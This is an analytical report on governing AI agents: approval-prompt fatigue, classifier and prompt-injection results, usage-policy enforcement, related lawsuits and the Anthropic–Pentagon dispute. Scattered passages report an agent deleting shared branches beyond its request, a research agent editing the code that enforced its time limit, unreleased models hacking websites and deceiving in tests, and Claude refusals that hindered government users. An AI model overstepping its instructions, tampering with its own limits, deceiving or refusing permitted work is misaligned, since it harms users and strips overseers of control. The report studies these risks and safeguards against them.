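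### What a 97 per cent approval rate means

Anthropic justified the change with data on how often users accept approval prompts. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had earlier reported a rate of 93 per cent, and by August the rate was 97 per cent.

A high approval rate does not prove that a reviewer is careless. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves about 99 per cent of the requests it sees (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). A better measure is the share of dangerous requests a reviewer stops.

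Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, who knew it was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. In each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, because testers refused only six commands that the classifier missed.

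The testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This decline is called approval fatigue. After dozens of harmless requests, people expect the next one to be harmless and stop reading. A prompt that people nearly always accept therefore gives little protection against the rare request they should refuse.

The experiment probably overstates the problem somewhat, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Anthropic also gains commercially if its agents can run for hours without interruption. Still, a developer sees far more than 50 prompts in a working day, and the gap between 13.6 and 89 per cent is too large for these objections to explain easily.

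Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks. Many of those rejections may be about the quality of the work rather than its safety, but they suggest that people read a plan more carefully than a command they are asked to approve after dozens of others.

### How users escape the prompts

Frequent prompts also lead people to turn protection off, much as bank customers opted out of the overdraft rule. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode. Many users had written standing rules that let the agent run any program in a common language such as Python, which in effect lets it do almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues found the same kind of rule among a sizeable minority of OpenAI's staff. A strict default can therefore leave some people less protected than a looser one would.

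Users rely more on automatic approval as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that the share exceeds 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when needed.

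That is plausible, but the data cover only people who signed up after September 2025. Anyone who reached 750 sessions by the following February was an unusually heavy user and may have preferred automatic approval from the start. More interruptions could also mean experienced users attempt harder tasks. The figures do not show whether the interruptions came in time to prevent damage.

### How much depends on the model

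An evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs helps separate the effect of the approval setting from that of the model. The testers used prompt injection, which hides malicious instructions in material that an agent will read. They ran 72 such attacks ten times each. The attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 19 per cent of attempts with full access and 5.8 per cent with auto-review, so the setting prevented about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. No attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode, and only 0.09 per cent did in bypass mode. Training had already made those models resist nearly all the attacks, so the setting could prevent very few.

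The setting matters more when the agent misunderstands its own user. In an example adapted from Anthropic's internal log of such incidents, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a software project). The agent deleted the branches on the shared server that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the copies on one computer.

Anthropic does not say which permission mode was on or whether anyone lost work permanently. But the agent evidently had enough access to delete shared branches in response to a vague request. An approval prompt might not have saved them, since a user who had just asked for a clean-up would expect a deletion. If the server had blocked the agent from deleting shared branches, they would have survived whatever the user clicked.

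The classifier is meant to catch this kind of mistake, but an earlier version missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had consented to.

### Regulating the interface

Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, propose that the law regulate what an agent's users see and can do on screen. They point out that legislatures already do this elsewhere, for example by requiring an unsubscribe button in marketing emails. They examined 22 publicly available agents and identified six design patterns that a law could require, though each has problems.

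| Design pattern | Doubts that Feng and colleagues raise |
|---|---|
| Visible reasoning, plans and actions | The stated reasoning may not match what the model did; too much detail overwhelms people |
| Controls for interrupting the agent or taking over | The system must still deal with actions that are half finished |
| "Watch mode", which makes the user supervise on sensitive sites such as banks | The software may miss a sensitive page or interrupt too often, and people can watch without paying attention |
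| Rules that the user writes, including when to seek approval | Rules may be ambiguous or malicious, and the agent may nudge the user towards approving |
| Memory that the user can inspect and edit | Vendors may bury the controls in a menu |
| A sandbox whose condition the user can see | Nobody has settled what to measure, and a poor measure could give false reassurance |

Feng and colleagues would start with the patterns that vendors have least reason to adopt voluntarily. Many vendors already show an agent's reasoning because customers like it, but few report whether the sandbox is working, so sandbox reporting would come first. The principle is sound, but this choice seems premature, because a legislature can hardly require vendors to display a measure that nobody has defined. The interrupt control is a better candidate because a regulator can use it during a task and check whether the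 agent stops and what it leaves behind.

The study describes interfaces but does not test whether any of the patterns reduces harm. Passi and Singh, who studied scientists testing agents in a computational biology laboratory, explain that a control such as a pause button helps only if the user knows what the agent has done and when to stop it. They argue that vendors and employers must give users the information, time and authority they need to intervene. Otherwise the user becomes a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a failure that others were better placed to prevent.

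### Limits that work before the damage

A company could instead let its agents act freely, keep records and review them later. Reed and colleagues argue that such review no longer controls the risk when AI acts autonomously. An agent's account of its reasons may be unreliable, and one breach reveals little about whether the system will repeat it. A company that monitors its agents closely also creates evidence against itself, so it may prefer not to know what they do. It can then comply with the rules formally while having little real control over its agents.

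This argument favours technical limits that take effect before the agent acts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes control over what an agent can see from control over what it can do, and places the second at the moment of action. The agent must also be unable to change the limit. Passi and Singh report that when the company Sakana AI tested a research agent in 2024, the agent responded to a time limit by trying to edit the code that imposed it. Codex makes its own settings folder read-only, which blocks one way for an agent to change its limits.

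Technical limits can also fail. Reed and colleagues warn that training may reward agents for getting around guardrails. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers misled auto-review into approving commands, and that it does not check what an agent does inside the sandbox.

Reviewing an agent's action afterward works well enough when someone can undo it. Claude Code lets the agent edit project files without prior approval because developers normally keep a version history and can restore earlier versions. But a version history can't undo the disclosure if an agent emails a customer list to a stranger.

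### A narrower approval rule

A law requiring a person to approve every action would be a mistake. It would forbid auto mode, which stopped far more dangerous commands than the testers did, and it would encourage users to look for ways around the prompts. Anthropic opposes such a mandate and says it is too early to prescribe any particular form of interaction. Its evidence supports opposing the mandate better than it supports holding off on all such rules. Approval fatigue is a reason to use fewer prompts, and a rule could require approval only where a mistake would be hard to reverse.

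Irreversible actions seem to be rare. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, although Claude itself made that classification. Requiring approval only for irreversible actions would therefore produce about 80 prompts per 10,000 actions. Requiring it whenever Codex left its sandbox would have produced 720 prompts in an illustrative set of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The two samples are not directly comparable, but a ninefold reduction would give people a much better chance of reading each request.

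Where the job allows it, restricting an agent's permissions is better than relying on a person to approve its actions. An agent that only needs to read a database should have a login that cannot change it, so that nobody has to catch a dangerous command before it runs. But someone has to configure each new permission, and an agent that is too restricted cannot do useful work. A shopping agent, for instance, must be able to pay, so the bank should enforce a spending cap and the buyer should approve anything above it.

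A statute could require vendors to ship agents with approval switched on for a short list of consequences, such as deleting shared data without a backup, sending confidential information outside the organisation, or making a payment above a limit the user has set. A list of commands would work less well, because the same command can send code to a private repository or make it public. The approval prompt should also describe the action's effect, such as "Delete 14 shared branches, nine of them created by colleagues", because a line of code may not give a person enough to judge.

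Vendors could accept most of this fairly easily. Anthropic already lists sending code or secrets to outsiders among the actions the classifier should never approve, so a user who wants to do it must leave auto mode or run the command personally. It is harder to decide whether users may switch off the required approvals. Users can decide for themselves if only their own files are at risk, but if the agent handles other people's medical records or money, the law has a better reason to reserve that choice for the employer and hold the employer responsible for it.

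A regulator could check compliance by planting dangerous commands in test sessions, as Anthropic did, and counting how many the default configuration stops. It would have to keep changing the commands, because a vendor could otherwise train its classifier to recognise the test.

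## Usage policies: how vendors enforce their own terms

A sandbox limits an agent whatever its user intends, but a usage policy works only if the vendor notices a breach and responds to it. Vendors can close a customer's account without anyone else's approval, but if that isn't enough, they have few legal claims to bring. Outsiders can't tell how many breaches vendors miss.

### What two policies forbid

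OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* both forbid designing biological or nuclear weapons, breaking into other people's computers, fraud and the sexual exploitation of children. They differ more on uses that are often legal.

| Use | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Political campaigning | Forbidden | Forbidden if deceptive or meant to suppress votes |
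| Police work | Requires OpenAI's approval | Making or suggesting decisions in criminal justice is forbidden |
| Sexually explicit content | Forbidden if violent, non-consensual or involving minors | Forbidden |
| Training other models on the output | Forbidden if the new model is meant to replace OpenAI's | Forbidden without permission |
| High-stakes decisions about people | Forbidden without human review | A qualified person must review the recommendation and be able to change it |

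The requirement for human review resembles the rules on health insurers. An insurer that uses Claude to recommend denying care must have a qualified person "meaningfully review" the recommendation and must tell the patient that it used AI. It can approve clinician-ordered care without review, since a mistaken approval doesn't hurt the patient. But Anthropic does not forbid insurers from penalising reviewers who disagree with the model. It also exempts internal analysis that is not the final recommendation, which might include a forecast like nH Predict's.

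The two vendors could also treat automated rent-setting differently. OpenAI requires human review of automated actions in housing that materially affect people, so a landlord who let OpenAI's model set rents without review might be in breach. Anthropic's list for housing covers applications, evictions and foreclosures but not rents.

Vendors can change these rules whenever they like. OpenAI lists 14 revisions since February 2021, when it barred customers from building tweet generators. Until late 2022 it made developers register their applications, and then it switched to monitoring the applications for violations. The latest revision requires approval for national security work and for reselling direct access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI and Anthropic also make exceptions for particular governments, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over such terms.

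### Customers and their users

Anthropic applies its usage policy to everyone who submits input to its models, including people using another company's product built on Claude. Contract law may not bind those people to the policy. For example, if a tutoring company builds a homework app on Claude, the company has accepted Anthropic's commercial terms, but a pupil using the app has accepted only the tutoring company's terms and may not know that the app uses Claude.

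If the pupil uses the app to harass a classmate, Anthropic can demand that the tutoring company stop her. Anthropic can also cut off the company, but then every other pupil would lose the app too. The tutoring company is better placed to act because it can close only her account, provided its own terms contain matching rules. OpenAI offers developers moderation tools for policing their own users.

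### Detection and the published numbers

Anthropic and OpenAI both monitor use of their models. Anthropic may respond to a suspected breach with a warning, a limit on use, a suspension or a permanent ban. OpenAI lets users appeal. Some safeguards block a reply immediately, though Anthropic notes that a block does not by itself mean the user broke the rules. Security researchers and life scientists can apply for looser safeguards.

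Vendors publish some results of their enforcement. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusive users since February 2024, or about two a month. Anthropic's August 2025 threat report described a criminal who had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. That November, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against roughly 30 targets and broken into a few.

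In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using Claude's output to train their own models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy developer could easily match, so an individual account might not have looked suspicious.

None of these figures shows what share of breaches the vendor caught. Forty networks could be most of those operating or a small fraction, and the vendors chose which cases to describe. A rise in the number of banned accounts could mean more abuse, better detection or the same people opening new accounts, and some of those banned may have done nothing wrong. A vendor could give a better estimate by reviewing a random sample of conversations and publishing the share that broke its policy, ideally with an outside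 auditor checking the work.

Even that would miss some of the breaches that matter most for deployment conditions. The published cases mainly concern hackers, propagandists and rival developers, whose requests may reveal their purposes. But an insurer sends the model the same patient records whether or not its doctors read the denials they sign. To enforce a human-review requirement, the vendor would have to inspect how its customer works, and it has little commercial reason to do so.

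### What the vendor owns

Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that many of these terms would be hard to enforce in court. They begin with copyright, which gives ordinary software licences much of their legal force. Anyone who copies a protected program without permission infringes the copyright, even if they never agreed to a licence. A software company can therefore attach conditions to its permission and sue people it has never dealt with.

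Henderson and Lemley doubt that AI vendors can use copyright to enforce their terms. American copyright protects works by human authors, and the Copyright Office has concluded that works produced by a machine alone do not qualify, which excludes much of a model's output. They think the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are probably unprotected too. If so, the vendor has no copyright to license and must rely mainly on contract.

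A contract binds only those who agreed to it, and the usual remedy for a breach is compensation for the vendor's own loss. If a customer breaks a usage policy by generating 10,000 fake product reviews, shoppers and honest sellers lose money, but the vendor has still collected its fee and may have little loss to claim. A court could order the customer to stop, but the vendor would normally have to show that money could not repair the harm.

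Federal law may also override the contract claim. The Copyright Act displaces state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. In 2024 a federal judge in California relied on a version of this principle to dismiss claims by X, formerly Twitter, against a company that had copied public posts from its site. A vendor that uses its terms to control copying of unprotected output could face the same objection. Henderson and Lemley acknowledge that no court has directly decided whether the principle covers machine-written text, but they expect it would.

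A ban on training rival models is the usage term most open to legal challenge, because it restricts what people do with text the vendor doesn't own and protects the vendor mainly from competition. A promise not to use a model for weapons has much less to do with copying and should be easier to defend.

Henderson and Lemley see advantages in this weakness, since enforceable terms could deter independent research as well as competition. OpenAI, for example, forbids "unsolicited safety testing". Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislatures to decide which uses of AI are unlawful. That seems right for research and competition, but legislation is slow. Until legislatures act, a vendor's refusal of service may be the only check on some harmful uses. A vendor that runs the model on its own servers can refuse service without owning any copyright.

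### Microsoft and the Azure accounts

In December 2024, Henderson and Lemley noted that AI companies had not yet tried to enforce their restrictions in court. That same month, Microsoft filed a related kind of case against a group it calls Storm-2139 over abuse of the Azure OpenAI Service, which sells access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* accuses the defendants of a scheme to generate unlawful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

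The group had allegedly used credentials stolen from paying customers to enter the service, then resold the access. If so, its members were intruders, not customers who had broken their agreement with Microsoft. Microsoft's original claims relied on laws against computer intrusion, trademark misuse and racketeering, among others, and did not include breach of contract. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) classifies the suit as a trademark case.

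A federal judge in Virginia allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the company called instrumental to a scheme to bypass AI security (Grande, 2025, *Microsoft Pushes To Thwart 'Scheme' To Bypass AI Security*). In February 2025, Microsoft named developers in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam (Akin Gump, 2025, *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*). The seizure order seems to be the latest significant ruling, and there is no report of a judgment on the merits.

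The seizure was useful because it could disrupt the business before Microsoft had identified everyone behind it. Collecting damages from someone in Iran would be far harder. The case did not test Henderson and Lemley's argument about contracts, because Microsoft did not need the court to enforce its usage policy.

### Amazon's terms and Perplexity's shopping agent

Amazon tried to use computer intrusion law against an AI agent that users had authorized to shop for them. Perplexity, an AI start-up, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant, which can shop for users. Amazon told Perplexity before and after Comet's release in 2025 that the agent was not allowed in its store. In November 2025, Amazon sued, accusing Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for someone, in violation of Amazon's terms (Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues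 to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025)).

The dispute centred on Perplexity's design choice not to send a user-agent string showing that the Assistant was active. A user-agent string is a short label that a browser can send to each website to identify the software making the visit. With that label, Amazon could have blocked the agent without going to court.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon an injunction that barred Perplexity from using agents on Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the data the agents had collected, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The Ninth Circuit put the injunction on hold and then vacated it on 4 August.

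Judge Milan Smith explained the decision in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026). The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation. The Assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for using the page but never connect directly to Amazon's servers. The judges concluded that the shopper accessed Amazon, using the Assistant as a tool. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary shoppers criminally liable for helping Perplexity. A similar claim under California law failed for the same reason.

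Smith limited the ruling to the evidence before the court. He left open whether, on different facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant closely enough to count as entering Amazon's servers itself. He also wrote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September, in the latest reported ruling (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)). Amazon then turned to contract. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes an amended complaint, filed on 21 September, which accuses Perplexity of making a statement to the appeals court that was inconsistent with evidence from its own servers. If that evidence concerns how the Assistant is controlled, it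 could reopen the question that Smith left undecided.

Enforcing the conditions through contract is also difficult. Amazon can close the accounts of customers who break the conditions they accepted, but it would then lose customers it wants to keep. To hold Perplexity liable, Amazon would probably have to show that Perplexity had itself accepted the conditions or had wrongly induced customers to break them.

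After Meta declined to remove Amazon from its AI assistant, Muse, Amazon blocked the assistant without waiting for a court to act. Amazon showed users a message saying that unauthorised agents violate its Conditions of Use. It complains that Muse, too, fails to identify itself while browsing.

A legislature could require agents to identify themselves to websites, much as Utah requires of chatbots talking to people. Websites could then enforce their own terms without suing anyone, but a dominant retailer could also shut out competitors. Amazon launched agents of its own in 2025, and Perplexity says Amazon's lawsuit is an attempt to suppress a rival product. A disclosure rule would therefore need a second rule on when a large platform may refuse a customer's agent. Agent vendors can also choose to respect such refusals. Anthropic's policy already forbids users to circumvent other platforms'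 terms.

### Licences on open-weight models

A vendor that releases an open-weight model gives up its most effective remedy, which is closing the user's account. People run their own copies, so the vendor cannot monitor their use either, and it can enforce its terms only through the licence. If Henderson and Lemley are right that nobody owns a copyright in the weights, the licence is just a contract, and someone who gets a copy from a third party without accepting the terms is not bound by them. Even a valid copyright would help only if the vendor could identify the person and sue in a court with jurisdiction over them.

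Meta's usage policy for its Llama models prohibited military use, yet Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them at an institute of the People's Liberation Army, had adapted an earlier Llama model for military intelligence work. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it could not disable the researchers' copy, and an American court judgment would have little effect on a Chinese army laboratory. A few days after the report, Meta announced that American defence agencies could use Llama, an exception it could make because it had written the prohibition itself.

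These licences still influence companies that have assets and a reputation to protect. A hospital's lawyers will probably read the terms before the hospital installs a model, and Meta could find the hospital if it ignored them.

### When a broken promise is deception

The public cannot enforce a usage policy, but a regulator may be able to act if the vendor misleads people about enforcing it. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive or that a particular customer relied on the claim.

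The FTC has already applied this idea to content rules. In September 2025, the FTC and Utah accused Aylo, which runs Pornhub, of claiming to strictly prohibit child abuse material and non-consensual videos while doing little to block them. Aylo settled, so no court ruled on the theory.

Whether an AI vendor's usage policy is deceptive would depend largely on its wording. A rule forbidding customers to build weapons is an instruction to them, so one customer's breach does not make it false. OpenAI's statement that "we monitor and enforce policies" describes its own conduct. It would be deceptive if OpenAI did almost no monitoring, but probably not if a reasonable system missed some abuse. Anthropic writes that it "may" suspend users who break its rules, so a deception claim based on one missed suspension would be even harder to make.

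A vendor could avoid a deception charge by promising less. The FTC could then argue that weak enforcement is unfair, but it would have to show substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by benefits. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It usually seeks an order governing the company's future conduct, with penalties for violations. Such an order could make a voluntary promise to monitor users legally binding, even if the vendor later removed the promise from its website.

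In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies with companion chatbots to explain, among other things, how they enforce their own terms and age limits. It opened a separate investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic in summer 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. On 14 October the agency sent each company a demand, more than 50 pages long, for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi (2026), *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives (Curi (2026), *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

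The FTC's request for both marketing materials and internal records suggests that it wants to compare what the companies told customers with what they did. These are demands for evidence, and there is no public sign yet that the agency has accused either company of breaking the law. The inquiry followed incidents in which the companies' unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests, so the FTC may focus on how the companies controlled those models and say little about how well they police their customers.

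## Anthropic and the Pentagon: a usage commitment the customer refused

Unlike a private customer, a government that dislikes a vendor's usage policy can punish the vendor as well as buy from another. In February 2026 the US Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, demanded that Anthropic drop two restrictions on military use of Claude. Anthropic refused, and the department designated it a "supply chain risk" twice, under two different statutes. Congress created that status to keep dangerous suppliers out of government computer systems. A judge in San Francisco ruled one designation unlawful in August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September.

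### The two forbidden uses

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the terms. Anthropic's policy for military users was looser than its public one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which the model could pick a target and launch a strike without a person deciding.

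These promises were purely contractual. Claude ran on systems that Anthropic could not enter, so the company could not read the department's prompts and might never have known if the department had broken its promise. It also could not change the model or shut it down, whereas vendors can cut off an ordinary customer's access.

The restrictions did not seem to worry the department at first. After 18 months of vetting, it gave Anthropic clearance to work on Top Secret projects.

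### "Any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began negotiating over GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be catastrophic. He also argued that existing law was not written for the kinds of surveillance AI makes possible. For example, an agency might lawfully hold scattered records about millions of people, and a model could combine them into a profile of each person.

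The second reason is why the word "lawful" did not reassure him. A lawful-use term only commits the customer to obey rules that already bind it, so it permits anything the law has not yet forbidden. The department would also usually be the first to decide what the law allows, often in secret.

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree.

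He said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin observed that the two threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second implies that Claude is essential to it.

The complaint about a veto had some basis. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic had proposed in December that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception. He called this a demand for an "approval role" in operations. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any control beyond its usage policy. Anthropic may have meant the calls as a concession, but a commander who had to call the company during an attack would depend on it.

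Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then ordered that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

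### OpenAI's deal

OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. Hegseth's January order applied to any contract for AI services, so a vendor signing afterward would ordinarily have had to accept the lawful-use term.

Lin's ruling mentions a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on, but it does not set out OpenAI's terms. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed the layer as "safety theater". He was a competitor writing on the day of the ban, so his opinion is weak evidence of how well the layer works.

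If OpenAI's safety layer is software that can block a request, the department accepted a control that could interrupt an operation, which Anthropic's contractual promises could not do. If the layer cannot block anything, it protects people less than the term "safety layer" suggests.

Hegseth claimed that other vendors had no such concerns, which may be truer of their negotiators than of their staff. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

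### Two statutes and two courts

The designations rested on similar laws with some important differences in wording.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law on defence systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
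| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in San Francisco | The D.C. Circuit, the only court allowed to review such an exclusion |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |

Both statutes require a written finding that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Anthropic also asked the San Francisco court to strike down the two orders Trump and Hegseth announced on social media, so Lin was judging a much wider set of punishments than the D.C. Circuit was.

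### Lin's reasons

Lin temporarily blocked the Section 3252 designation and both social media orders in March. In August she ruled against the government on nearly every claim without a trial, because the important facts were undisputed.

The judge held that Section 3252 is aimed at covert acts such as hacking, not at a supplier's open insistence on a contract term, and that an American software vendor does not become an "adversary" by being stubborn in negotiations.

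She also found little evidence of danger. The department's case rested on a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. The government later stopped defending that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a sabotaged new version. But the department and its contractors test each new model, and the department decides whether to install it. Government lawyers countered that these models are too large and opaque to evaluate like hardware. That worry is reasonable but applies to every AI vendor, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

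The remaining reason was the department's distrust of Anthropic, which Lin concluded was retaliation for speech. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" in his post. This is unusually direct evidence of motive, because officials included the company's public statements in their written reasons.

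The government's best reply is that Hegseth tied the threat to a contract term on 24 February, which suggests that signing would have ended the matter whatever Amodei had said in public. Lin answered that the government had undercut this in its own court filing by saying that the department feared tampering "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". By then the press had also been covering the dispute for weeks.

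Lin's ruling is hardest to dispute on Hegseth's order to defence contractors, because the government conceded that no statute allowed him to bar them from all commercial dealings with Anthropic. She also found that the department had skipped required steps. For example, Hegseth's notices to Congress did not discuss which milder measures he had considered.

### The majority's reasons in Washington

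In April, the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation while the case continued. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, then with Iran (quoted in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the department had "ample support" for seeing a risk. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A dispute also arose over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation then under way, which left the department unsure whether the model would perform when needed.

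Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail (quoted in Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority left it to the President and the Secretary of War to balance such risks, according to Stanciuc's *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026).

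The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It found the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. Section 4713 normally requires notice before an exclusion but allows a delay for urgent national security reasons. The majority thought Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond. Lin had found no emergency that justified acting before giving notice.

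The two courts drew very different conclusions from what seem to be some of the same incidents. Lin discussed refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the overseas case, an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a comment to a contractor. Nobody at Anthropic tried to stop the operation, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection. Those facts make an interruption look unlikely, but the majority asked whether Hegseth had enough support for his judgment, and judges defer heavily to officials on national security.

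A more serious gap in the reasoning is that the two contractual bans could not have stopped Claude during an operation, because Anthropic had no access to the installed model. Only Claude's training could make it refuse, so deleting the bans from the contract would not have removed the risk of a refusal. The majority's concern makes more sense for future versions, since a vendor with strong moral objections has more reason than its rivals to train a model to refuse. The department could still test each version before installing it.

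### Judge Henderson's dissent and the word "manipulate"

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Clearinghouse reports that her dissent concerned the statute's definition of a supply chain risk, which she evidently thought Anthropic did not meet. She had sharply criticised Hegseth's decision at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the same hearing.

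The text supports arguments on both sides. "Any person" is broader than "an adversary", so the government did not have to show that Anthropic was one. Training a model to refuse certain tasks could also count as manipulating its design to "deny" its user a function.

But "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions. Courts often read a general phrase in light of the specific examples before it, and an openly stated restriction is neither hidden nor malicious. The broad reading also covers too much. Anthropic has disabled Claude from helping to make biological weapons, which also denies users a function. If that is manipulation, nearly every vendor that trains its model to refuse dangerous requests poses a supply chain risk. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts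 of its ruling when Congress's words point to different threats.

### What the rulings leave in force

The two rulings can both be in effect because they concern different orders. The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the department keep Claude out of its own systems and stop contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor on department projects. Lin ruled that the ban across all federal agencies and the order to cut commercial ties are unlawful. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, had already restored access to Anthropic's models in April after her temporary order, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

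Contractors may still go further than the law requires. Lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that they consider whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor that eliminates them to be safe will be following much of the order that Lin struck down.

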